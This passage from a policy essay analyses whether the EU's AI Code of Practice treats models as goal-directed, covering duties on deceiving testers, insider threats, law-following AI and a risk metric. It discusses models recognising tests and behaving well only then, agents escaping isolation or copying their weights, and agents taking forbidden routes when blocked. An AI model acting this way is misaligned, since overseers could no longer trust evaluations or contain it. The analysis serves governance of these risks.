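The danger is that one can describe almost anything this way. Dennett's own example was a lectern, which one could say wants to stay where it is, but he replied that this description predicts nothing people did not already know. He also held that having beliefs is little more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, which critics such as John Searle rejected. A regulator can use the language of goals where it improves predictions without settling whether models have minds, which is roughly what the Code's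 drafters did.

### Five duties without a goal

One way to test how much the Code relies on models having goals is to ask which duties would change if models had none.

| Duty under the Code | Would it change if models pursued no goals? |
|---|---|
| Set risk tiers based on capability | Very little |
| Reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers | Yes, it would lose its purpose |
| Protect against models as insider threats | Partly, because weaker isolation might be enough |
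| Describe how the model is meant to behave | No |
| Report serious incidents | No |

The risk tiers for weapons and hacking would stay the same, because people could misuse a capable model whatever its tendencies. Even the tiers for loss of control would keep some of their purpose, since speed alone could cause people to lose track of automated AI research.

The duty on deception differs in addressing the concern that a model might behave well because it recognises the test. A model without goals might still behave differently in a test whose tasks did not resemble real ones, but the Code deals with that separately by requiring realistic evaluations.

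Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of real tasks. In 500 realistic test tasks, testers would expect ten such actions, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 24,000. Now suppose that the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. The testers would expect one forbidden action, and the chance of seeing none rises to 37%. Running 5,000 tests would bring the expected number back to ten. But if the model recognises every test, extra tests are useless, and the testers have to disguise the tests or find evidence inside the model. Nobody would write a rule requiring this for a product that could not respond to being tested. (Volkswagen's cars could, but only because engineers had programmed them to.)

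The insider-threat rules depend only partly on models having goals. A company would also want to isolate a model without goals, since the model's code might contain errors or an outsider might hijack it. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include both accidental leaks and "hostile operations" by AI models. Isolation can be much weaker if it only has to withstand accidents, and not something trying to escape.

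The duty to describe intended behaviour does not necessarily treat the model as an agent. The company must set out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to discuss. This resembles guidance for an employee, but a lift also ranks instructions, since a firefighter's key overrides the passengers' buttons. Incident reporting does not depend on the model's goals, and the five-day deadline applies whether a model copied out its own weights or a thief did.

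Of these five duties, one depends entirely on models being goal-directed and another depends on it partly. A different selection would produce a different count, and most of the Code's paperwork duties would stay the same even if models were not goal-directed. None of the five requires anyone to believe that a model has intentions in the human sense. The Code treats models as agents only in the sense that they are goal-directed systems, and only where this affects what a company should do.

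### Is the vocabulary a mistake?

In their September 2026 paper, Lasser-Chere and colleagues object to psychological language in AI governance generally. They argue that words such as "learning", "trust" and "values" carry assumptions from the study of humans, who have bodies and life histories. Organisations that use these words may treat an agent's good record as evidence of character, or hold the agent responsible instead of the people who configured it.

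Their main legal example is the AI Act's ban on systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques. They say this applies criminal law's concept of intent to a statistical process and directs enforcement towards what the system meant to do. But the ban applies to people who sell or use such a system. It also covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a regulator can enforce it by proving the effect, without proving the objective.

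Their other example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which professed love for a journalist in February 2023. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and it limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think that describing the problem as a shift in output statistics would have suggested other safeguards, such as software that detects the shift. But they admit that they cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering, and that the limit was defensible anyway.

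The Code already meets some of their demands. They want to replace "values" and "character" with "behavioural dispositions", which means nearly the same as the Code's term "propensities". They are right that a model's account of its own reasoning is not independent evidence of its behaviour, because the same process produces both. Evaluators who read a model's reasoning under the Code should treat it as a clue and check it against logs that the model cannot edit.

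Purely statistical language also has a drawback, because it leaves out what an agent is likely to do next. An engineer who hears that an agent's outputs have "deviated from their expected profile" learns that something is wrong, but not that the agent will probably try another route once the first is closed. Describing the agent in terms of its goals (the intentional stance) gives the engineer that warning, but doesn't imply that the agent deserves trust or blame.

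### Should AI agents have legal duties?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes going much further than the EU. O'Keefe and colleagues note that modern law commands only human beings, and that an animal can act but cannot break the law. They want to impose legal duties on AI agents directly, make those duties about as broad as the ones that apply to people, and require companies to design agents that rigorously obey them. Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but they think this is no longer necessary because current AI systems can read and reason about ordinary legal texts.

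They are mainly concerned with government, where an agent loyal only to its superiors may carry out an illegal order that a human official might refuse. Suing afterwards may achieve little, because officials and the state often have immunity. This is a good reason to care how agents are designed. An agent that respected computer-crime law would also have stayed out of the supplier's billing system.

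It is less clear why the duty should belong to the agent. The Code's entry on "lawlessness" already compares a model's conduct with a person's legal duties, but leaves the company to deal with the result. A legislature could build on that comparison by requiring companies by law to design agents that refuse to do what would be illegal for a person. The agent has no money to pay a fine, and the company would have to do the design work either way. Imposing the duty directly on the agent would probably not make it safer, though it might make the law tidier.

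Faroldi sees a stronger reason for addressing norms to the agent itself. He argues that law can address human beings because they respond to reasons, and must do so because they are too unpredictable for physical restraints alone and their inner states are hard to observe. He believes that sufficiently general AI agents would meet the same conditions, though they would respond to reasons only "if properly designed". Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such a design. If observers cannot distinguish an agent that accepts a rule from one that only appears to, a regulator would be unwise to relax containment just because the agent seems law-abiding.

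### How quiet was the concession?

The drafters worked openly. The Commission appointed them, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, and they revised successive drafts after outside comments, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. People had several months to object to a rule about models deceiving their testers. Faroldi served on a working group for the Code.

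The Act's articles on general-purpose models never mention deception or a model's goals, and Recital 110 refers only briefly to control and alignment. The detail appeared in a voluntary document that neither the Parliament nor the Council voted on as legislation. Elected politicians therefore never had to decide whether the most advanced models need different rules because they can work around obstacles. China's safety frameworks describe the risk of AI seizing control much more directly, but they are not binding either.

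### What an open concession would change

The EU could amend Article 55 to require providers to assume that a model may work around its safeguards to reach an outcome. This would mainly affect companies that have not signed the Code, because the law itself would then require them to test for such behaviour. The amendment would not give models rights, and it would not need to mention minds.

It could also change which safeguards companies choose. Faroldi wants the next version of the Code to separate measures for tool-like systems, such as filters, from measures for agents. For agents, he recommends testing whole sequences of actions and checking that an agent's objectives do not drift. James's example suggests another test that would be useful, in which testers give the agent a task, block the permitted route and count how often it takes a forbidden one.

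For agents in restricted settings, Faroldi suggests that risk could be the probability-weighted sum of rule violations:

R = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

Each p is the probability that the agent breaks a particular rule during a task, and each w is a weight for how serious that would be. Suppose the office agent uses a password nobody gave it in 1 task out of 10,000, with a weight of 100. It overspends in 1 out of 2,000, with a weight of 20, and emails an unapproved address in 1 out of 500, with a weight of 5. Each rule contributes 0.01, so R is 0.03 per task. A regulator could set a maximum R and compare one version of the agent with the next. The weights would be a matter of judgement. The probabilities would be useless if the agent behaved better in tests than in use, so the measure depends on the rules about deception. Faroldi does not think the measure would work for fully general agents,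 because nobody could estimate the probabilities.

The most serious objection to an open concession is that companies might use it to shift responsibility onto the agent, as Lasser-Chere and colleagues and the critics of electronic persons feared. Legislators could address this in the same amendment by stating that a model's unexpected behaviour is no defence for its provider. They could also require every company to name a person who answers for each agent it runs, including those it is only testing. AI agents would then have a human officeholder behind them, as Rajagopalan finds every earlier non-human legal person did, without becoming legal persons themselves.
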